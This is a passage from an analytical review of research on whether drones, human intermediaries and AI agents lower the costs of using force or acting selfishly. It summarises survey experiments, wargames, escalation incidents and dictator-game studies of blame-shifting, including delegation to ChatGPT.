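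The 263 people sampled in India were also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But whether an aircraft had a crew made no significant difference to whether they would shoot one down or retaliate for losing one. They were also much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may have accustomed Indians to border clashes. If so, Americans' restraint over lost drones may depend on how tense relations already are.

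CNAS set the chance of a loss at 50% for both kinds of aircraft, which let it isolate the effect of having a crew on board. In a real dispute the chances would probably differ, since its own respondents were much more willing to shoot at drones. Some of Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams worried about this. Losing a drone matters less, but a drone may also be less likely to complete the mission, and approval depends heavily on the chance of success. Drones could therefore increase support for using force less in practice than in studies that hold the danger constant.

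### Do drones stop people from looking for alternatives?

Walsh and Schulzke's main experiments found that drones had a smaller effect. In one, Americans repeatedly chose between two attacks. Features including the weapon, the aim, the likely civilian casualties and the chance of success varied at random, which makes it possible to estimate how much each one mattered. Respondents were more likely to choose an attack by drones than one by ground troops, but barely distinguished between drones and crewed aircraft. The chance of success and a high risk to civilians both mattered more than the choice between drones and ground troops.

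In another experiment, a representative sample of 1,000 US adults read about a plan to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen. The odds of giving the attack the strongest possible support were 28% lower among people who read about ground troops than among those who read about drones, after adjustment for age, party and other characteristics. In an online panel of 1,202 people, they were about 36% lower. Drones and crewed aircraft again received similar support. People who read about ground troops expected more American casualties, but the weapon had little effect on how people rated the chances of success or civilian deaths. This suggests that people preferred drones to ground troops because drones put fewer soldiers in danger, although the researchers had told the drone group that no American personnel would be at risk. The researchers gave no such hint in their experiment with paired attacks, which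 produced the same ranking of weapons.

Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones would rarely determine whether a country goes to war. They point out that more than 70% of Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq without drones making it more popular. They think the choice of weapon could change the outcome only if opinion were already closely divided.

The danger to the crew probably explains why crewed aircraft got as much support as drones here, while Lin-Greenberg and CNAS found clear gaps. In the Yemen scenario, the militants probably had no weapons that could hit a plane, whereas Lin-Greenberg and CNAS gave the enemy a 50% chance of attacking the aircraft or shooting it down. If people already think pilots are safe, removing the pilot changes little. Walsh and Schulzke note that the political advantage of drones should therefore be greatest against an enemy with good air defences,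 where the drones of the time were least useful.

Walsh and Schulzke rejected moral hazard on the basis of an experiment that tested a narrower question. About 1,150 people from an online panel read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants, with one group reading about drones, another about crewed aircraft and a third about ground troops. Half of each group read that the alternatives to American intervention were likely to work, and the other half that they were unlikely to. Walsh and Schulzke reasoned that if drones create a moral hazard, people should stop caring about alternatives when drones are available, because a drone strike puts their own side at so little risk.

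Good alternatives still reduced support for every kind of attack. They cut the odds of choosing a higher level of support by about 49% for drones (regression coefficient −0.666), 37% for crewed aircraft (−0.462) and 55% for ground troops (−0.791). The difference between drones and ground troops is well within the margin of error, but that margin is wide, so drones could still make people somewhat less interested in alternatives without this experiment detecting it.

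The result is compatible with drones making people more willing to use force overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of people support a ground attack when nothing else will work and 35% support it when there is a good alternative, while the figures for a drone strike are 65% and 50%. A good alternative reduces support by 15 points for both kinds of attack, so by Walsh and Schulzke's test there is no moral hazard. Yet drones raise support by 15 points whether or not there is a good alternative, and as many people support a drone strike when there is one as support a ground attack when nothing else will work.

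Walsh and Schulzke write that support was roughly the same for all three weapons in this scenario. But their regressions analyse each weapon separately, so they measure the effect of alternatives, not the difference between weapons. Their other experiments found higher support for drones than for ground troops. If people support more attacks because the losses fall on foreigners instead of their own soldiers, that is moral hazard in the ordinary sense. Walsh and Schulzke did show that people don't become indifferent to whether an attack is needed.

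The alternatives in the story were to drop weapons to the Iraqi troops or to fly in more Iraqi troops. Either way, the fighting would continue and Iraqi soldiers would face the danger. An American who preferred these options might have wanted to avoid violence, or might only have wanted someone else to do the fighting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether drones make people give up on diplomacy.

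### Civilians on the other side

Kaag and Kreps's argument also depends on people caring little about the foreigners who bear the risk. Walsh and Schulzke found some evidence against this. In one experiment, they led some respondents to expect few civilian deaths from an attack and others to expect more, then described the same outcome to everyone. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families. The effect was weaker when the precise weapon came from a crewed aircraft. They think this is because people can more easily imagine how the deaths could have been avoided when the weapon is accurate and no soldier was in danger.

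In a further experiment, support fell when the planned attack put civilians at unnecessary risk, even if the targets directly threatened the United States. It fell further if respondents learned that the attack would break international law. A more recent experiment by Allison, Herzog and Sukin, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, also found that Americans preferred strikes that would kill fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. Success was important in Lin-Greenberg's surveys, but those surveys didn't vary the danger to civilians.

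Drones may therefore make an attack easier to support because they put fewer soldiers at risk, but their promised precision may also make people less willing to excuse civilian deaths. That reaction can restrain a government only if the public hears about the deaths, which is far from certain when strikes are secret or happen where few journalists can go.

### From approval to decisions

None of these experiments included presidents or defence ministers. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that people far senior to the officers in the study usually decide whether to use force, but argues that lower-ranking officers still matter because they choose which aircraft to send, and some will later advise political leaders or become leaders themselves. The public influences decisions less directly, by making some of them politically damaging. Walsh and Schulzke point out that leaders sometimes go to war without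 majority support, so a change in public approval doesn't necessarily lead to a matching change in the number of wars.

People may also infer more from the word "drone" than the researchers intended. They might assume that the target is minor or that the operation will be over quickly, and support it for that reason. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) addresses this problem, which survey researchers call a lack of information equivalence. Lin-Greenberg fixed the odds of success, which removes one source of such guesses but leaves others.

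Most experiments on autonomous weapons have used American respondents, and many have used terrorist targets. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that such targets may inflate approval. The same concern applies to Walsh and Schulzke's scenarios in Yemen and Iraq, but less to Lin-Greenberg's and CNAS's, where the opponent is a state.

More fundamentally, Kaag and Kreps describe a change that happens over years. They fear that leaders who get used to cheap strikes will stop asking whether each one is justified, and that voters will stop paying attention. The experiments could miss this change because participants judge a single imaginary strike and have no time to form such habits. They could also exaggerate the effect of drones by drawing attention to a choice of weapon that most voters would never notice in the news.

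### When the machine chooses the target

In all of these scenarios, a human pilot still decides whether to fire, and the drone faces the danger in the pilot's place. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision at the time, would take over some of the choice as well. That makes them a closer parallel to an AI agent acting for a firm, and people seem to like them less than piloted drones.

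*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares support for six military uses of AI in nine countries. Fully autonomous systems that use lethal force were the least popular in every country. Systems that keep a human involved in the decision had more support, and those that only advise human decision-makers had more still. Removing the human reduced support more when the system could kill than when it couldn't. Even so, average support for fully autonomous lethal systems was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

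Older evidence suggests that protecting soldiers can overcome some of the resistance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61% of participants supported autonomous weapons when they were described as protecting US soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the weapons were described as offensive and no more effective. Because the descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of protecting soldiers. The same review covers a 2024 Japanese study by Arai and Matsumoto, whose participants showed no significant preference for remotely controlled weapons over autonomous ones. They cared more about avoiding civilian casualties than military ones.

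Support for lethal autonomous weapons may also depend on competition between countries. In a survey of 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?* finds more support among people who favour AI in general, hold militarist views or see other countries as competitors. People who dislike the idea of a machine deciding whom to kill may accept such weapons if they think a rival will build them anyway.

These newer studies mostly measure what people think of a weapon, not whether officers would start an operation with it, which Lin-Greenberg tested. But they cast doubt on one part of Kaag and Kreps's forecast. More autonomy may make each strike cheaper for the government, as Kaag and Kreps expect, but also make the public less comfortable with it. A government could then find an autonomous strike harder to justify to the public than one by a remotely piloted drone, even though neither puts its own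 soldiers at risk.

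## Have states with drones used force more often, and did it escalate?

Between 2011 and 2013, US forces tried to capture high-profile terrorists three times and carried out 200 drone strikes, although officials said they preferred capture. Kreps and Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, give these figures in a 2021 article for Good Authority, along with an estimate that the strikes killed 1,000 people, 86 of them civilians. They see the gap as a sign of moral hazard. Unlike the survey experiments, this evidence comes from a government's actual conduct, but we can't tell from it what the government would have done without drones.

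A drone strike may replace a raid by troops or a bombing by a crewed aircraft. It adds to the number of attacks only if it replaces neither. Suppose the United States carried out 200 drone strikes. If it would otherwise have carried out 30 raids and 50 bombings, drones added 120 attacks. If it would have sent bombers every time, drones added none. Ord notes that much of the campaign took place in Pakistan. It is hard to imagine the United States sending troops there on scores of raids, so drones probably did add attacks. But Kreps and Lushenko concede that nobody can prove this, and they call the evidence circumstantial.

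The effect of drones on who dies also depends on what they replace. In the early figures from Pakistan that Ord cites, drones killed 17 intended targets for every civilian, compared with four for Pakistan's special forces and three for its army. But if the state would not otherwise have attacked, a drone strike kills people who would have lived, however accurate it is.

Kreps and Lushenko also suspect that drones lead to riskier strikes, because armies will act on weaker information when their own people are safe. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including children, and the general in charge said his forces hadn't had time to study the suspects' movements. But a bomb had killed 13 US personnel at Kabul's airport three days earlier. His forces were rushed because troops on the ground were in danger, so the crew of a bomber might have made the same mistake.

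### Do states fight more once they have drones?

Comparing states with and without armed drones doesn't isolate the effect of the drones, because a state with a hostile neighbour is more likely both to buy drones and to fight. Drone owners would therefore fight more than other states even if the drones changed nothing. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, followed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats such as terrorism were one reason among several for getting them.

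*The Small-State Drone Advantage*, a master's thesis (Hung, 2024), tracks crises between pairs of states that include a militarily weak one, year by year from 2000 to 2020. A crisis could be anything from a serious threat to open fighting. Pairs without drones had a crisis in about 3.8% of years. The estimated increase with drone possession was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. After Hung adjusted for wealth, military capability, type of government and alliances, the estimate was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Neither estimate is statistically significant.

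This null result is weak evidence that drones make no difference. The margin of error in the simpler comparison runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.1, and a rise that large would mean over 50% more crises. The adjusted comparison is even less precise, and it relies on alliance data that stop in 2012, so it seems to miss most of the years in which small states used armed drones.

Hung had no reliable record of when states acquired drones, so he counted a state as an owner from the year it first used one in an attack. This measure treats states that bought drones but never attacked with them as having none, and it counts other states as owners only once they are already fighting. Hung also points out that drones might embolden some small states and deter the enemies of others, so the average effect could be close to zero even if drones have large effects in particular cases.

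In June 2017, Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone three to four kilometres inside Pakistani territory and informed Tehran, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Lin-Greenberg mentions incidents like this one that led to no serious escalation. They suggest that Iran was willing to send drones across the border, but they don't show whether it would have sent crewed aircraft, or none at all, if it had no drones.

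In January 2024, Iran did strike targets in Pakistan, and Pakistan struck back two days later. An analyst in Islamabad told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that Pakistan's government and military had been under immense pressure to respond. Pakistan said it used drones, rockets and other weapons fired from a distance, according to The War Zone's *Pakistan Strikes Back At Iran, Targeting Militants Near Border*. Pakistan could therefore retaliate without risking pilots, but the pressure might have produced a response anyway. The intruder's actions seem to have mattered more than whether it had a crew, since Pakistan tolerated a stray surveillance flight far better than an attack.

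### More first moves, less escalation

Lin-Greenberg thinks drones make states more willing to start military operations but make those operations less likely to grow into wars. Escalation here means that a conflict intensifies or spreads to new places. The theory covers crises short of war in which a drone replaces a crewed aircraft. It does not predict that adding drones to an ongoing war will calm it.

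Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) gives three reasons to expect less escalation with drones. Drones gather intelligence that can prevent a dangerous misjudgement, their attacks are less of an affront to the target's honour, and their owners have less reason to retaliate when they lose one. Losing a machine causes less anger than losing a crew, and it does less damage, so the owner has less need to destroy the weapon that brought it down.

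Russia's behavior in 2015 fits this account. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Lin-Greenberg writes that Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. But the cases differ in more than the presence of a crew, because the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, and a government that ignores one incident may not ignore the next.

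In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave the seven wargame teams the same invented crisis, changing only the type of plane and the resulting deaths. A hostile state had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over an ally's territory, and the teams had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, while three read that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

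| Response | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crewed plane |
|---|---|---|
| Planned military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces in to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Relied on diplomacy, threats or shows of force | 4 | 0 |

Three of the seven teams ordered strikes, and they were the three that had lost a crew. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance of that match would be one in 35, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few teams. The players' discussions also fit the theory. Players joked about the lost drone, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel whose team had lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

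Teams that lost a drone showed restraint, but they worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One threatened to use force if it happened again. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, another first agreed to destroy the missile site and only later settled for a show of force. No opposing team played the hostile state, so the game shows how Americans might respond to one loss, but not how the other side would react to that response or where the crisis would end.

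The difference doesn't seem to come only from the deaths of the crew. In Lin-Greenberg's follow-up survey of 158 officers, respondents wanted tougher retaliation for a crewed aircraft than for a drone even when the pilot survived, which suggests that the danger to the pilot also matters.

There is some support for this from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American aircraft. Lin-Greenberg found that the United States generally refused to acknowledge lost drones but often protested, or did more, when it lost a crew. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale. There is also some evidence that drones led to extra missions. According to Schleusener, *The Remote Revolution* describes both superpowers using drones for reconnaissance that would have been politically impossible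 with crews aboard.

The United States also stopped short of an armed response in 2019, after Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. Lin-Greenberg writes that President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been in the drone, and that the United States responded with a cyberattack. But according to the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times, the US military nearly launched airstrikes. Both accounts can be true, since the loss brought two hostile states close to fighting even though having no pilot aboard made it easier to hold back.

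### Easier targets and misread signals

If drone owners retaliate less, their rivals have less reason to avoid attacking drones. Lin-Greenberg tested this in wargames in which an intruder flew towards an airbase that American forces used. All three teams that faced a crewed attack jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a lost or defecting pilot, and worried that shooting it down could widen the conflict. Only one of the four teams that faced an attack drone explicitly discussed that danger. Teams were also more willing to shoot at the drone without first taking steps such as firing warning shots, partly because a drone has no pilot on board to see them.

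NATO countries behaved similarly in 2025. They tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but intercepted three Russian jets in Estonian airspace in September without firing. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* gives this as an example of Lin-Greenberg's pattern, in which drones provoke more shooting but not necessarily a larger conflict. Two researchers at the Dutch organisation PAX were more pessimistic in 2018, arguing, as ExecutiveGov reported, that both sides use force more readily because states are more willing to send drones and their opponents are more willing to shoot at them.

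Using force more often gives states more chances to misunderstand each other. In a 2018 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, Woodhams and Borrie point out that governments keep their rules for using drones secret. A state that spots a drone may not know whether it is armed, what its owner intends or even whether the owner still controls it. In December 2017, an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after a technical failure. China accused India of invading its airspace, but the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy.

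Israel's response to an Iranian drone in February 2018 was much more violent. After shooting the drone down in its own airspace, Israel bombed the Iranian forces in Syria that it believed had launched it. During the raid it lost an F-16 fighter jet, apparently to a Syrian missile. Woodhams and Borrie call the strikes a significant escalation of Israel's involvement in the Syrian war. The wargame on retaliation did not cover this situation, because it tested whether a state will fight over a drone it has lost, and Israel had lost nothing when it attacked. A drone's intrusion may anger the country it enters much more than its loss angers the country that sent it.

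Lin-Greenberg accepts that a state that shows restraint after losing one drone could respond more forcefully to repeated shootdowns, particularly if it has few drones to spare. The wargames presented one loss at a time, so they can't show when that would happen.

### Large numbers of cheap drones

Recent wars have involved far more drones than these incidents. By March 2026, Russia was sending hundreds of attack drones into Ukraine every day (Dara Massicot, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In the Middle East, Iran was using drones and ballistic missiles against US bases, infrastructure and civilian buildings. The United States, Israel and the Gulf states were responding with interceptor missiles, fighter aircraft and attacks on Iran's launch sites.

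Dar (2026) explains in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics* how cheap attacks can push a defender towards escalation. If a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that stops it costs $1 million, the defender spends 20 times as much as the attacker on each drone and runs down its stock of missiles. Destroying the launch sites then looks better than waiting for the next wave, and the defender has less time to decide. The strikes on Iranian launchers fit this reasoning, but Iran was also firing ballistic missiles, so the strikes would probably have happened without any drones. Neither war can show whether drones make states start fighting, because both armies had many other reasons and means to fight.

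Analysts have drawn mostly pessimistic lessons about drones from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare* argues that drones have lowered the threshold for using force between the two countries, made it harder to tell who attacked and left commanders less time to decide. The Irregular Warfare Center adds that drones could turn a short conflict into a long one. CASS, a Pakistani think tank and so not a neutral source, cites an analyst who thought that India switched to drones to avoid losing more aircraft and pilots. If so, drones let India keep attacking after crewed flights had become too risky. But they may also have replaced heavier air raids that would have killed more people, and we can't tell from this account whether they did.

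The fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2026 is a clearer example of drones adding a capability rather than replacing one. Afghanistan turned to commercial drones and homemade flying bombs mainly because it had few working combat aircraft, according to the defence publisher Janes. Without drones, it would have had little means of attacking from the air. Although these weapons were cheap, Pakistan did not limit itself to an equally cheap response. South Asia Times' *The TTP's Leap into Drone Warfare* reports that in March Pakistani aircraft struck military sites in Kabul and the province of Nangarhar, including a workshop that had launched drones into Pakistan. The aircraft also hit ammunition stores, and relations were already bad, so the drones were at most one cause of the raid.

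### Threats that cost little to carry out

Drones can also change what a state achieves by threatening force. Military theorists have long held that an expensive threat is more believable, because a government that sends an army to the border shows that it is serious. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, who argues that cheap threats are more believable in long conflicts. Her reasoning is that the target wants to know whether its enemy can keep fighting, and a state can keep up a cheap campaign for longer.

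Suppose a government wants a concession that it values at 50, and the target could hold out for ten months. A ground campaign at 10 a month would cost 100, so the target can expect the government to give up. A drone campaign at 1 a month would cost only 10, so the government would gain by carrying out its threat, and the target may give in before the first strike. Counts of attacks would then understate the effect of drones, because they leave out threats that succeeded without an attack.

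Zegart bases the argument on surveys of 259 experienced foreign officers between 2015 and 2017. The surveys show what officers find believable, but not whether governments give in. Stanford FSI says the argument applies when only one side has armed drones, which has become less common, and concerns drones more advanced than the Predators of the time. A threat that takes little sacrifice to carry out may also convince the target that the strikes will continue, but it gives little sign that the government would make greater sacrifices if they failed.

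### The target's response is part of the cost

States with drones could use force more often and still have less severe conflicts. Suppose a state flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival's border, the rival shoots down one in ten, and half of those shootdowns lead to fighting. That averages one shootdown and 0.5 fights a year. With drones, the state flies 40 missions, the rival shoots down one in five, and only one shootdown in 20 leads to fighting. Shootdowns rise to eight a year, but fights fall to 0.4. If the state flew 60 drone missions, there would be 12 shootdowns and 0.6 fights a year, which is more fighting than with crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's evidence suggests that losing a drone is less dangerous than losing a crewed aircraft. It doesn't show how many extra missions states fly, so we can't tell from it whether drones lead to more fighting overall.

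The decision rule counts retaliation as part of the harm that falls on the principal, here the government that sends the drone. Using a drone spares that government the loss of a pilot, but much of the remaining harm depends on how the target responds. Pakistan responded mildly to an Iranian drone in 2017, while Israel responded to one in 2018 with airstrikes, which did Iran much more harm. A government that wrongly expects restraint will underestimate the harm to itself when it decides to launch.

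The photograph firm's risk also depends on how its targets respond. Shop owners who would hire a lawyer after getting a paralegal's letter might delete one that software had obviously written, and the firm would then have less reason to hold back. But the firm would be wrong to count on being ignored if enough angry recipients joined together to sue.

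## Do people feel and receive less blame when someone or something else acts for them?

Drones protect soldiers from physical danger, but the owner of the photograph firm never faced any. If anything stops the owner from threatening innocent shops, it is more likely to be guilt or fear of blame. An agent that reduces either might lead the owner to do things they would not do in person. Economists have mostly studied this in laboratories, with small sums of money, and at first only with human agents.

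Most of these experiments use a version of the *dictator game*. One person, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give to a second person, who has to accept whatever the dictator offers. A dictator who cared only about money would keep as much as possible, but many people don't. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes a version by Dana and colleagues in which 26% of people who decided alone chose the selfish option. When two dictators decided together, and the selfish option went ahead only if both chose it, 65% chose it.

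The game measures selfishness directly but risk-taking only indirectly. A dictator knows what the recipient will lose, while someone who takes a risk doesn't know whether any harm will follow. The stakes are also tiny compared with those of a lawsuit or an investment. But guilt and the fear of punishment can deter people from risky acts as well as selfish ones. If acting through an agent weakens these feelings in the laboratory, we have some reason to expect riskier acts elsewhere, though we can't tell how many.

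### Hiring someone to be selfish or to lie

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either divided money with a recipient or hired agents to divide it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. The agents had no direct stake in the split, but a principal who wanted to keep more could choose an agent who tended to give less, without having to ask for a selfish split. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, summarise the explanation as follows. Delegation spreads responsibility, so the principal feels less responsible because someone else made the choice, and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

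Delegation doesn't always hurt the recipient, though. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the most selfish people feel little guilt, so an agent would be of no use to them and might give away money they wanted to keep.

People also use agents to lie. In Erat's *Avoiding lying* (2013), a significant fraction of people had an agent deceive someone when they could have told the lie themselves. More did so when the lie would do more harm, which suggests that people are more drawn to using an agent when they would feel guiltier lying themselves. But some of them may have delegated only to avoid making a decision. Gawn and Innes (2019) controlled for that wish and for preferences about payoffs and probabilities, and still found people more willing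 to lie through a delegate than directly. Delegation therefore seems to lead some people to tell lies they wouldn't otherwise have told.

### Avoiding guilt and avoiding punishment

A principal might delegate to feel less responsible or to escape punishment, and either motive can be present without the other. An owner may feel bad about harm that nobody will trace, or may feel no guilt but still worry about angry customers. In the decision rule, guilt is part of the moral cost, while a punishment that takes money from the principal works more like a higher cost share.

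The recipients in Hamman and colleagues' experiments couldn't retaliate, so the results point to guilt or some other private motive. Bartling and Fischbacher added the option to punish. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a principal, an agent and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 apiece. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair one gave the principal and the agent 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The principal could choose the split or leave the choice to the agent, who couldn't refuse. In some sessions, one recipient could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. In one variation, the principal could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

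| How the unfair split came about | Average points the recipient took from the principal |
|---|---|
| The principal chose it and could not have delegated | 3.70 |
| The principal chose it but could have delegated to a person | 4.27 |
| The principal delegated to a person, who chose it | 1.31 |
| The principal chose it but could have delegated to the die | 4.64 |
| The principal delegated to the die, which landed on it | 2.98 |

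When a human agent chose the unfair split, recipients took 3.96 points from the agent, so most of the punishment had shifted away from the principal. Principals seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when recipients couldn't punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. In this experiment, fear of punishment was a stronger reason to delegate than the wish to feel better, although the two groups had only about 35 principals each.

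Principals who delegated also earned more, averaging 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.73 for those who chose the unfair split themselves and 4.80 for those who chose the fair one. When other students played the game for ten rounds, recipients continued to spare principals who delegated, and the share of principals who did so rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

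Even so, letting principals delegate did not lead to more unfair splits when recipients could punish. About 39% of groups ended with an unfair split when principals could delegate, and 38% when they couldn't. Principals avoided blame by handing over the choice, but 60% of the agents who received it chose the fair split. An agent that always did what earned the principal the most would have chosen the unfair split every time.

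Recipients might be less forgiving of a principal who used such an agent. Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In their experiment, the chance of an unfair split was about 39% before anyone had acted. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the agent's choice of the unfair split raised it to 100%. By this measure, the principal bears almost none of the responsibility. Suppose instead that agents chose the unfair split 95% of the time and principals behaved as before. The chance would start at about 70%, delegating would raise it to 95%, and the agent's choice would add the last five points. The principal would then bear about five sixths of the responsibility (25 of the 30 points).

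The measure predicted punishment better than theories based only on unequal outcomes or bad intentions, but its predictions weren't exact. When an agent chose the unfair split, recipients aimed about a quarter of their punishment at the principal, much more than the first calculation implies. The measure also puts all the responsibility on principals who used the die, because a die can't be responsible for anything, but recipients took fewer points from them than from principals who chose the unfair split directly.

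### How little the agent has to do

Using an intermediary can reduce blame even when the intermediary can't refuse. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) had 64 people play a game in which the first player could split $10 with a recipient or sell the right to split it to an intermediary, who had to pay whatever price the first player set. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. First players who kept the whole $10 lost $5.22 on average. Those who sold the right for $10 lost $4.30, only about 18% less, though this also left nothing for the recipient.

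*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) found a similar effect when the agent could choose only between two unfair splits. People punished the dictator less and the agent more than when the dictator chose one of the splits directly. They did not punish the agent more when the agent could only start a random draw between the splits. Apparently, an agent attracts blame of its own only if it seems to have made a choice. If so, software that appears to weigh up a case should attract more blame than software that follows a fixed rule.

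Intermediaries don't always reduce blame. In another of Coffman's games, the first player could let a third party take money from the recipient. First players who ended up with $10 lost $3.67 with the third party and $4.08 without, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that using a spokesperson to announce an unfair split could backfire. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

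Acting through an agent can reduce the credit people get as well as the blame. Coffman also found that people gave smaller rewards for charitable giving when an intermediary's role was more obvious. It therefore makes more sense for principals to delegate acts they are ashamed of than acts they are proud of. Bartling and Fischbacher begin their paper by quoting Machiavelli, who gave princes the same advice.

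Some people claim to have delegated when they haven't. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) uses an ultimatum game, which is like a dictator game except that the recipient can reject the offer. The proposer could let a third party choose the offer, and the recipient couldn't check who had chosen it. A significant number of proposers chose the offer themselves and blamed the third party. The owner of the photograph firm could likewise write a threatening letter and call it a software error, unless the firm's records showed otherwise.

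### Can a machine be the excuse?

The result with the die suggests that delegating to a machine might relieve people of some blame, but less than delegating to a person would. A chatbot is more likely than a die to draw blame away from them, since it writes like a person and can appear to have reasons.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a recipient and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% of people used ChatGPT, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and those who did gave the recipient significantly less. To test whether this had to do with ChatGPT's apparent responsibility, they also ran a version in which an ordinary program followed the same steps. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to use it.

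People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the lower transfers don't prove that it made them less generous. Someone who already planned to keep most of the money may have wanted an excuse. But generous people were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish ones, so if the AI had made no difference, its users should have given more than the others, and they gave less. Selfish principals in Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal's experiment also preferred to decide for themselves. Cheap AI agents might change the behavior of fairly decent people more than that of people who never felt guilty.

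The largest study, Hüholt and Szech's *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), directly compares AI with human agents. In it, 5,639 people chose between two real donations, a default of $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child and an alternative of $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The experimenters paid out one choice in ten. Before choosing, half of the people could hand the decision to another participant, and the other half could hand it to an AI they knew almost nothing about.

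In the first study, of 800 participants, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. People who delegated rated their feeling of responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the agent was an AI. This is only a correlation, and people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

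Some participants learned that their decision was hypothetical and that nobody would receive a donation. If people delegate to avoid responsibility, they should delegate more when the decision is real. Participants delegated to the AI slightly more when the decision was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%). But they delegated to a human agent less when it was real (15.9% against 20.7%). Hüholt and Szech had not predicted this, and a simple wish to avoid responsibility can't explain it.

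Hüholt and Szech think that people persuade themselves that AI is good at moral decisions to justify delegating one to it. People who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The theory predicts the higher rating for real decisions in the AI group, but the difference is small. Another possible explanation is that people think harder about what an AI can do when a real donation depends on it.

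The reasons people gave in the first study fit the theory less well. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI. Because more people chose the AI, the two groups had about the same number of people giving this reason, 12 and 13. Most of the AI's extra popularity came from the 30 people who said it would make a better decision, while only one person said this of the human agent. Hüholt and Szech would call that a convenient belief, and it may be, but it could also be sincere, even though the AI was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the decision themselves.

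Nobody in this experiment could gain money by delegating, and both charities save children's lives. The experiment shows that people will let an AI make a hard moral choice for them, but not that they use one to escape the consequences of doing something wrong. Tontrup and Sprigman's study comes closer to showing that, though ChatGPT seems to have had little or no influence on the amount in their study.

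An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl appears to contradict Hüholt and Szech, but the two studies gave people different options. Gogoll and Uhl let people delegate a decision that affected a third party to either a computer or a person, and Kirchkamp and Strobel report that 73% chose the person. Hüholt and Szech offered each participant only one of the two. Gogoll and Uhl also let observers reward or punish the choice, and observers rewarded delegation to a person more. People may prefer a human agent when others are watching and still find an AI useful when the alternative is to decide alone.

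### Sharing a decision with a computer

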